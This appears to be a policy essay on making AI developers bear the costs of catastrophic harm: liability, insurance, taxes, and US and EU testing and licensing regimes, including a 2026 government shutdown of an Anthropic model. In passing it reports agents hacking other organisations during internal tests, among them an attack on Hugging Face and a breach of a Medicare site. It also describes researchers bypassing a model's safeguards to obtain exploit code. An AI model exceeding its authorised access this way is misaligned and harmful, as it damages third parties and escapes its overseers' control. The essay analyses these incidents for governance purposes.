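This loss is an externality, but AI developers aren't solely responsible for it. Their orders make a stoppage more likely, while the manufacturer decides how well to protect itself. The United States also depended on Korean memory makers before the AI boom, so a war in Korea would have threatened its supply anyway.

The boom could eventually make the supply of memory chips more secure. High prices give memory makers the money and incentive to build factories, although these take years to complete. New factories in several countries would make a war or an earthquake in one country less damaging to the supply. But if phone and computer makers respond to the shortage by turning to Chinese suppliers, Beijing could gain a new way to pressure their home countries.

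## Making companies pay: liability, insurance and taxes

If developers bear too little of the cost of the harm they cause, a government can let victims sue them, make them buy insurance or tax them. Each policy can raise the developers' share of the cost while letting them choose their own safeguards, which is useful when officials understand the models less well than the developers do. But someone has to put a price on the harm, and harms to national security are unusually hard to price.

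### Courts or regulators

If victims could recover all their losses, a developer would have reason to buy every worthwhile safeguard, and no official would have to decide which ones those are. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that decide whether society should rely on lawsuits or on safety rules set in advance:

1. Knowledge: lawsuits work better if companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them.
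2. Ability to pay: rules work better if a company could cause more harm than it can pay for.
3. The chance of a lawsuit: rules work better if victims often can't sue, for instance because they don't know who harmed them.
4. Administrative cost: lawsuits are often cheaper for society, because courts get involved only after harm occurs, while regulators have to check everyone.

Developers usually know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. But a hospital hit by a cyberattack often can't tell which model the hacker used, and a bad enough disaster would bankrupt the developer, so liability alone would leave developers with too little reason to be careful. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly by itself and that using both is generally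 better. Regulation can set a minimum safety standard for every company, and the threat of a lawsuit gives those with unusually dangerous models a reason to do more.

### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 million in expectation, a tenth of the total, however strict the law is. It would turn down a $200 million safeguard that halved the risk, as would the company in the first safeguard example, which also bore a tenth of the loss.

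Limited assets also affect which safeguards a company chooses. Suppose a faster way to shut the model down would reduce the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion. This safeguard would be worth $800 million to society but nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company already facing ruin has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

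*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, considers a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. It found that such a bill might bankrupt many AI start-ups but not a company as large as Microsoft. Valuations have risen a lot since then. The shareholders of a developer worth $2 trillion could lose the whole $1 trillion in the example, so limited assets would no longer weaken their incentive to prevent the disaster. Victims might still go unpaid, because much of the company's value is expected future profit, which the disaster could destroy.

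One proposal (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025) is that when an AI company can't pay for all the harm it causes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. With three developers worth $100 billion each, victims could recover up to $300 billion. The company at fault would still lose only its own $100 billion, so the proposal would add caution only by giving its rivals a reason to watch it. American nuclear operators have shared the cost of major accidents in a similar way since 1975, but they didn't set up an effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

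### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for a disaster before it happens if they could not afford the damages afterward. If a developer caused a smaller accident that revealed a risk of something far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The goal, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay about as much in damages as the harm they expect to cause.

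In the $1 trillion example, the company can't pay for $900 million of the expected loss. Suppose the same weakness has a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital network for a few days. Punitive damages of $18 billion for that accident would add the missing $900 million to the company's expected costs, because 5 percent of $18 billion is $900 million. But if the chance were only 0.5 percent, the award would have to be $180 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil accepts that the method works less well for disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents.

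A company might also prevent the warnings without reducing the danger. For example, it could block its agents from hospital networks but leave them able to attack anything else. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the risk of the accident is connected to the risk of the catastrophe. A developer would owe a lot if preventing the accident would also have made the catastrophe much less likely, and little if a narrow fix could have prevented the accident. This is a good principle, but a jury would have to estimate the connection for a disaster that has never happened.

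The US Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the $18 billion award is 180 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could cite a 1993 case in which the court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because of the harm that might have occurred. But in 2007 the court barred juries from punishing a company directly for injuries to people outside the case, a group that would include most victims of a future catastrophe.

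Punitive damages are one part of Weil's plan. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* lists two others: strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance can make companies less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by inspecting the company, charging more for bad practices or refusing to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when the benefits of these measures outweigh the harm from moral hazard.

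The answer depends first on how careless companies would be without insurance. If customers already punish a company for its accidents, an insurer can add little. The paper therefore expects the largest gains from rare, very costly accidents that hurt outsiders. Whether insurers achieve those gains depends on several other conditions:

- The policies are few and large, so that inspecting each company is worth the expense. People in the industry say that policies above about $100 million get far more attention.
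- The insurer specialises in the industry. Ideally it is a mutual, an insurer that its own customers own, because they gain directly from preventing accidents.
- The insurer has few competitors, which could otherwise copy its safety research or take the customers it has made safer.
- The law makes liability clear and strict. Otherwise, an insurer may find it cheaper to help a company avoid blame than to help it avoid accidents. Lawyers hired by cyber insurers have sometimes helped companies keep damaging findings quiet.

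The paper compares two ways in which a government could make insurance compulsory.

| | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses using AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Widely allowed | None for infrastructure failure or weapons of mass destruction |
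| Who can provide it | Anyone, including the developer's own subsidiary | A financially strong insurer independent of the developer |

Under the weak version, the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries and little would change. Under the strong version, insurers might refuse to take part. Insurers told Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6 to 10 percent of the insured amount each year, and Trout expects the market to fail for cover above about $500 million. The government could then encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers cover the risk jointly if the developers didn't form one.

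Even at an annual premium of 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. But the policy would cover only 0.2 percent of a $1 trillion loss, so it would barely increase what victims could recover. Its main benefit would be to give an insurer with money at stake the right to inspect the company.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favors insurers over auditors because an insurer has to pay if it misjudges the risk, while an auditor chosen by a developer has no comparable stake in being right. American car insurers fund crash-safety ratings because they too have to pay for misjudging risk. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that a mutual insurer set standards, review incidents and fund shared safety research. Trout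 works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the 2025 paper.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Utilities wouldn't build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't provide it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators carry insurance, directed victims' claims to the operators, and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers pooled their resources to provide cover.

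Each operator now buys a policy from American Nuclear Insurers, the successor to the original pools. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, every operator in the country contributes. In 2024 the policy and these contributions together provided about $16 billion in coverage. The law caps operators' liability at that total and leaves any further compensation to Congress.

The insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges more for those that do badly. It also seems to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study calculated from its premiums that insurers expected a serious accident once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a leading government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the accident record in 1992, the insurers' estimate was closer.

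This is encouraging, because insurers had very few accidents to learn from. But a reactor runs for decades and changes slowly, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. A reactor accident also happens at a known place with a known operator. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) adapts the nuclear arrangement, proposing compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal cover for the largest ones. That could help pay victims, but it wouldn't help them trace an attack to a model.

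### What insurers refuse to cover

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, leaving a gap that start-ups and specialist insurers hope to fill. Catastrophes were already mostly uninsured, because standard policies almost always exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Leading developers also struggle to get enough cover. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, people familiar with OpenAI's policy said it covered up to $300 million of emerging AI risks, though one of them put the figure much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford a mistake that causes many losses at once. An insurer can cover a thousand factories against fire because they won't all burn down at once, but a flaw in one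 popular model could affect every business that uses it.

Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what the insurance market can cover, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company's insurance also didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

One remedy is to sell the risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. The bonds' prices would also help show how likely investors think the disaster is. If investors wanted 5 percentage points of extra interest a year to risk losing everything, they would probably think the chance of the disaster was below 5 percent a year, because part of the extra interest would be their reward for taking the risk. But the contract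 would have to define the disaster precisely, and an AI catastrophe might not fit the definition.

Insurers also need better data. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system for reporting aviation safety problems. It notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still can't verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it.

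### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers have faced an unfamiliar kind of catastrophe before. Until September 2001, many American policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. In 2002 Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, with the government paying most of the losses above a threshold.

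*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying one part of that programme, the annual data call. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate the property damage, business losses and disability claims, and then how much they and the government would each pay. In one modelled attack on nuclear power stations, the losses exceeded $240 billion.

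For AI, the scenario might be an agent that disables several power companies, or a model that helps someone release a virus. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even rough estimates would be useful, because describing a disaster in detail makes people think about how to prevent it. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and all but the smallest insurers must take part. More than 700 companies may have done so in 2017, compared with 57 in a voluntary exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023.

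An AI disaster could spread around the world and set off others, a possibility that terrorism scenarios have not had to include. Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers could still reuse estimates they already have, because a blackout or an epidemic does much the same damage whatever caused it. They add that insuring against terrorism also looked hopeless in the autumn of 2001.

The exercise gives a good estimate of the size of the loss, but a developer deciding whether to buy a safeguard also needs to know how likely the loss is and how much the safeguard would reduce that likelihood. A $240 billion disaster represents an expected loss of $2.4 billion if its chance is 1 percent, but only $240 million if its chance is 0.1 percent. The exercise doesn't establish which probability is right. The Treasury would also have to ask about uninsured damage, because insurers that exclude AI from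 their policies could truthfully answer that a catastrophe would cost them very little.

### Taxes and subsidies

A tax can work without an accident, a victim or a lawsuit. In the $1 trillion example, the government could charge the developer the $900 million of expected loss that it doesn't bear. If a safeguard halved the risk, the tax would fall by $450 million and the company's own expected loss by $50 million. The company would save $500 million, the same amount as society, so it would be willing to pay $200 million for the safeguard.

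This only works if the tax falls when the risk does. A flat $900 million charge would give the company no reason to buy the safeguard, although the company might release fewer models. The federal fund for oil spills has this weakness because its money comes mainly from a fixed tax on each barrel.

Computing power is easier to measure than danger, so a government might tax computing power instead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) shows that such a tax could reduce safety. In the paper's model, competing developers divide their spending between making AI more capable and making it safer. Whether cheaper computing power raises or lowers safety depends on whether capability or safety improves faster as developers use more of it.

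Suppose a 10 percent increase in computing power makes a model 5 percent more dangerous but its safeguards only 2 percent more effective. Making computing power more expensive would then help. If the figures were reversed, it would do harm, and a subsidy would be better. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that as language models grow, their helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates, which doesn't clearly favour either policy.

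In the model, a very large subsidy to one developer can increase safety by discouraging its rivals from competing recklessly, even when a smaller one wouldn't. But a government would have to pick the right company, and that company would gain a great deal of power.

Subsidising safety directly is simpler. In an earlier example, a $30 million research project was worth $15 million to each of three developers, so none would fund it alone. A grant of slightly more than $15 million would make it worthwhile for one of them. Tsoy finds that subsidies increase safety spending and profits but require public money, whereas audits and fines cost the government less but reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI.

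Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a technology that could make many industries more productive but might also prove dangerous. In the model, the best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, because society learns about the danger over time and may be unable to undo the damage.

Suppose that using a new model throughout the economy has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in irreversible damage. A year of limited trials would reveal the problem but would cost $30 billion in lost benefits. Waiting is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of $50 billion. But a developer that bears a tenth of the damage has an expected loss of only $5 billion, so it would rather release the model immediately if it would earn $10 billion that year. A temporary $45 billion tax on immediate release would equal the rest of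 the expected damage and lead the developer to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, if the possible damage grows along with its productivity. A single policy for every industry generally isn't enough. An office can switch off a faulty model more easily than a power company can, so a higher tax on using new models in the power grid would make sense.

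In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie suggest charging for the danger of biological research more precisely, by adding each experiment's expected public cost to its budget. If a $500,000 experiment had a one in ten million chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic, the expected harm would be $1 million, and the funder would only have to decide whether the science was worth $1.5 million. A government assessment or compulsory insurance could set the price.

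An AI developer could do the same calculation before running a test in which it trains a model to be good at cyberattacks. But few experiments have well-measured risks, and a tenfold error in the probability would change the price tenfold.

### Attackers between the model and the damage

All of these policies are harder to apply to national security, because many of the worst AI harms, unlike most car brake failures, would involve a criminal or a hostile state. American courts sometimes hold that the attacker's crime, rather than the company's carelessness, caused the damage, especially if the company couldn't have foreseen the crime.

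Supporters of liability reasonably reply that developers test their models for this kind of misuse and publish the results, so they can hardly say they never expected it. But basing liability on what a developer knew could give it a reason not to test. Strict liability would avoid that problem, because the developer would pay whether or not it knew of the risk.

Victims would still have to connect the attack to the model. In an earlier example, hospitals suffered 130 attacks in a year, and a model accounted for ten of them. If the developer paid each hospital a thirteenth of its $10 million loss, it would pay $100 million in total, which equals the loss the model caused. But a court normally requires each victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused its loss, so a hospital with a one in thirteen chance that the model caused its attack would get nothing.

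Courts can relax the requirement to prove which company caused a harm. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed people harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share, because nobody could tell who had made each dose. Market share would be a poor guide for AI, since a popular model with strong safeguards might help fewer attackers than an obscure one without any. Victims who won in an American court would also find it hard to collect from a Chinese developer whose open-weight model the attackers had downloaded.

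Insurance can attract attackers. A kidnapper may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay a larger ransom, and hackers have the same reason to prefer companies with ransomware cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that insurers are much worse at preventing deliberate attacks than accidents. Insurers have had some success with kidnapping, where a few specialist firms cooperate to keep ransoms down.

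### Secret evidence and acts of war

Intelligence agencies may know who carried out an attack and which model the attacker used, but explaining how they know could expose their sources. In the United States, the government can keep such evidence out of a trial even if the victim loses as a result. The developer may hold other evidence in its own records.

One answer is to shift the burden of proof. In 2022 the European Commission proposed that courts should sometimes presume that an AI company's fault caused the harm unless the company could show otherwise, but it later withdrew the proposal. Supporters of insurance and taxes can also argue that an inspector with a security clearance could judge the danger in private. But the company would then find it difficult to challenge a charge based on evidence it couldn't see.

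If a state was behind a cyberattack, insurers may refuse to pay. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, cost insurers about $3 billion. Several insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck, which had claimed $1.4 billion, because its policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. By then Lloyd's had told its insurers to exclude the attacks that matter most for national security, state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself.

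A government could fill the gap by covering such attacks itself, as it does for terrorism. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that catastrophic AI risks may need government support alongside a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and special liability rules. If the cover were free, taxpayers would bear the cost and developers would have less reason to be careful. Charging each developer according to its risk would solve this, but the charge would effectively be a tax, and setting it would require the same estimate of the danger.

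### Diplomatic losses

Usually no one can claim damages for diplomatic harm. In the earlier example, an American AI agent's break-in at another country's tax office made a foreign levy on American companies more likely, at an expected cost of $50 million. None of those companies could easily sue the developer, because each would have to show that the levy resulted from the break-in. The American government lost bargaining power, but that isn't the kind of property for which courts normally award damages.

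A fixed penalty for unauthorised access to a foreign government's computers would avoid this problem. If officials were likely to discover half of all such intrusions, a $100 million penalty would cost a developer an average of $50 million per intrusion. The penalty should be lower if the developer reports the intrusion promptly, since it would otherwise have a strong reason to keep quiet.

The penalty would have to be the same for similar intrusions, even though a break-in during delicate trade talks could do far more damage than one a year later. Officials could set a higher penalty for a particular case, but they would then reveal to the other country how much the dispute was worth to them.

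## Government testing, licensing and export controls

Even if a government can't reliably estimate the cost of a danger, it can test AI models for it and forbid companies to release those that seem too dangerous. These measures can work before anyone gets hurt, and they don't require tracing an attack to a model or finding a victim who can sue. But officials have to judge the danger themselves, which the American government began doing in 2026 with very little law to guide it.

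### Why officials might judge better

Some of the information needed to judge a model's risk is secret. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign hacking group has been trying to break into a water company but lacks one skill it needs. The developer of a model with that skill may see only a product with slightly better test scores. The agency can't always share what it knows without exposing a source, but it can run its own tests on the model.

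A government is also accountable for more of the loss than a developer is, including hospital closures and damage to alliances. It can regulate every developer in the country at once. In Gan's model, limiting all three labs reduced the danger nearly four times as much as placing the same limit on one.

These advantages are smaller in practice. A minister may worry more about a blackout before the next election than about an epidemic in ten years, and may give little weight to harm abroad. An American rule also has little effect on Moonshot or Zhipu. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

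### What the state can see and stop

Governments can choose among several forms of control, and can combine them.

| Form of control | What officials can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Models that developers choose to submit | Nothing, unless they have some other power |
| Mandatory audits | Safeguards, records and past incidents | Bad practices, through fines or orders |
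| Approval before release | Every model above a threshold | A release |
| Resident examiners | Daily work, including on internal models | Nothing directly, but they can alert officials who have the power to act |
| Public ownership | Everything | Everything, including training |

Auditors check whether a company does what it promised, which tests of a model's abilities do not show. A model could pass every test even if nobody at the company reads the monitoring logs, and only an audit would reveal that problem.

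A company can normally sell a product until somebody shows that it is dangerous, but approval regulation requires the company to provide evidence first. In the United States, for example, a drug company can't sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed it. Drug regulators can rely on trials in patients, but AI regulators couldn't run an equivalent trial, because it would mean letting criminals use a new model to attack real hospitals.

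Approval before release also comes too late to prevent harm from models during internal use. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the agent that breached the Medicare site was also internal. Resident examiners would have a better chance of catching such problems. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks all year, and inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

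Regulators also need to make companies fix the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

Public ownership is the strongest form of government control. A state that owned the leading laboratories could end the race between them, and no shareholder would gain from a hasty release. The US Constitution requires fair compensation, so buying a developer worth $2 trillion would be extremely expensive. A cheaper option is a golden share, like the one the US government took in the steelmaker US Steel in 2025, which gives the government a veto over certain decisions.

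A government that owned an AI laboratory would be a poor judge of the laboratory's safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The government's plutonium plants at Hanford, in Washington State, left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste, which the Energy Department is still cleaning up. A nationalised AI laboratory could likewise harm people outside it, and it would still be racing against other countries.

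### From testing agreements to an executive order

The American government started with voluntary testing. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none.

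Testing the public version of a model shows how well its safeguards hold, while testing a version without safeguards shows what capabilities a thief, or a user who got around the safeguards, would have. If only the version without safeguards can carry out a cyberattack, officials know that the safeguards are what stops the public version from doing so.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and officials help choose those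 partners. The public may therefore wait well over a month for a model.

The draft that Trump refused to sign in May allowed 90 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), BGR, a lobbying firm, calls the cut a minor win for the technology industry and finds the rest of the order substantially the same. It adds that the industry still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory.

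The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that it nevertheless lays the groundwork for licensing, because the government will be able to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. However, the government will be able to do this only for hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological virus would fall outside the order.

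Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have required permits without a new law or existing statutory power, and that courts would quickly have stopped it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a power it already had.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and repairing software flaws.

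The Commerce Department's letter ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It applied even to the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter did not require the general shutdown that followed, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so users in the United States lost access too.

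The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no added capability.

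Anthropic had much to gain from that conclusion, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. Even a harmless bypass might justify some concern, because whoever found it within three days of the release might have found a worse one a week later. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This is a reasonable case for a short pause while experts examine the report, but a weaker one for the nineteen-day pause, since the government could have quickly run the same comparison with other models.

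*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic first agreed to security commitments, promising officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

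Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Since other models would do the same task without any trick, the filter probably inconvenienced programmers more than attackers. The promise of earlier testing may be more valuable than the filter.

The episode also showed a limit of testing before release. In the weeks before the launch, the American government, Britain's AISI and several private groups together spent thousands of hours helping to test Fable's safeguards. The Amazon researchers still found something these testers had missed or thought unimportant. A government that relied only on approval before release would have had no way to respond.

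### Licensing without a licensing law

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but limited access to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government had asked for the limit. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later, according to Axios. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, quotes the Axios report in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when a company may release its model.

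People who usually disagree with the think tank have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirms its author's warning, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme was really compulsory.

In July, CNBC reported that government officials had begun dictating which organisations could use new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denies that the government approves releases.

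Conner has the better argument. OpenAI could legally have ignored the request, but the government had just shut off a rival's best product. The main weakness in Conner's case is that it rests on only one shutdown and one delayed launch, and OpenAI might have limited the launch for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos model in April.

The system also lacks the protections that a normal licensing law gives applicants: published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework for voluntary testing in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, notes that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether a developer that took part could share its model with other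 governments. Britain's AISI tested Fable before its release, so a ban on sharing could prevent developers from using one of their most experienced testers.

Uncertainty about government approval can do harm even when officials approve every model. In August, senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that customers at home and abroad might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could cut off American ones without notice. Several allied governments had already drawn that lesson from the June shutdown. The senators also worried that developers would add excessive safeguards to avoid trouble with the government, making their models less useful to people investigating a cyberattack.

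### What Congress has considered

Congress could replace this improvised system with a law, and several members have tried. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models. The fine for not complying would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department would also have to study options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

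Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced another bill in July 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, and to pay at least $100,000 for each day a model was available in breach of the rules. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $100,000 in less than a minute, and would take in the daily minimum in Hawley's bill in about eight minutes. Unless the government charged far more than these minimums, a company could treat the fines as a small cost of releasing early.

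The text published by Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model as any model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so. This is broader than the June order's focus on hacking, and it would cover an open-weight model that seemed safe until a user retrained it. Handing the weights to officials for testing would create a second place from which spies could steal them, but officials could avoid most of that risk by testing the model on the developer's own computers.

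*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that on 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, an AI safety bill, by unanimous consent, and Republican Ted Cruz objected. A single senator can block a unanimous consent request, so the defeat doesn't show how a majority would have voted. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

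Some Republicans have supported regulation. In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the House. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Senators from both parties were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a legal duty of care. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but states could not step in if the federal government enforced it weakly. Florida, for example, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety controls. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI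 safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators would introduce the bill before the November election.

Most of these proposals focus on the release of a model. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold argues for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and better information about how companies use models internally. The worst known incidents of 2026 began in companies' own tests, so these measures might have helped more than another month of testing before release.

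### Europe's powers

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then tell the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes the Commission's powers to evaluate models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

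The largest possible fine for Anthropic is 3 percent of its turnover in the previous financial year, which came before most of its twelvefold growth. If the company had earned as much in every quarter of 2025 as it did in the third, the maximum in 2026 would be about $170 million, compared with about $2 billion at its current rate of revenue. The power to keep a model off the European market is probably a stronger threat.

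The first big test may be the formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that the Commission plans to open, according to Reuters, which cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December saying they could begin as soon as that month. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies about their containment and testing after their agents hacked other organisations, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

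The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the incidents. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that this includes an agent getting into another organisation's network. The companies could answer that they never meant to test anything there. If they win, the EU will have very little power over the unreleased models that have caused the most trouble, even though it has strong powers over models on the market.

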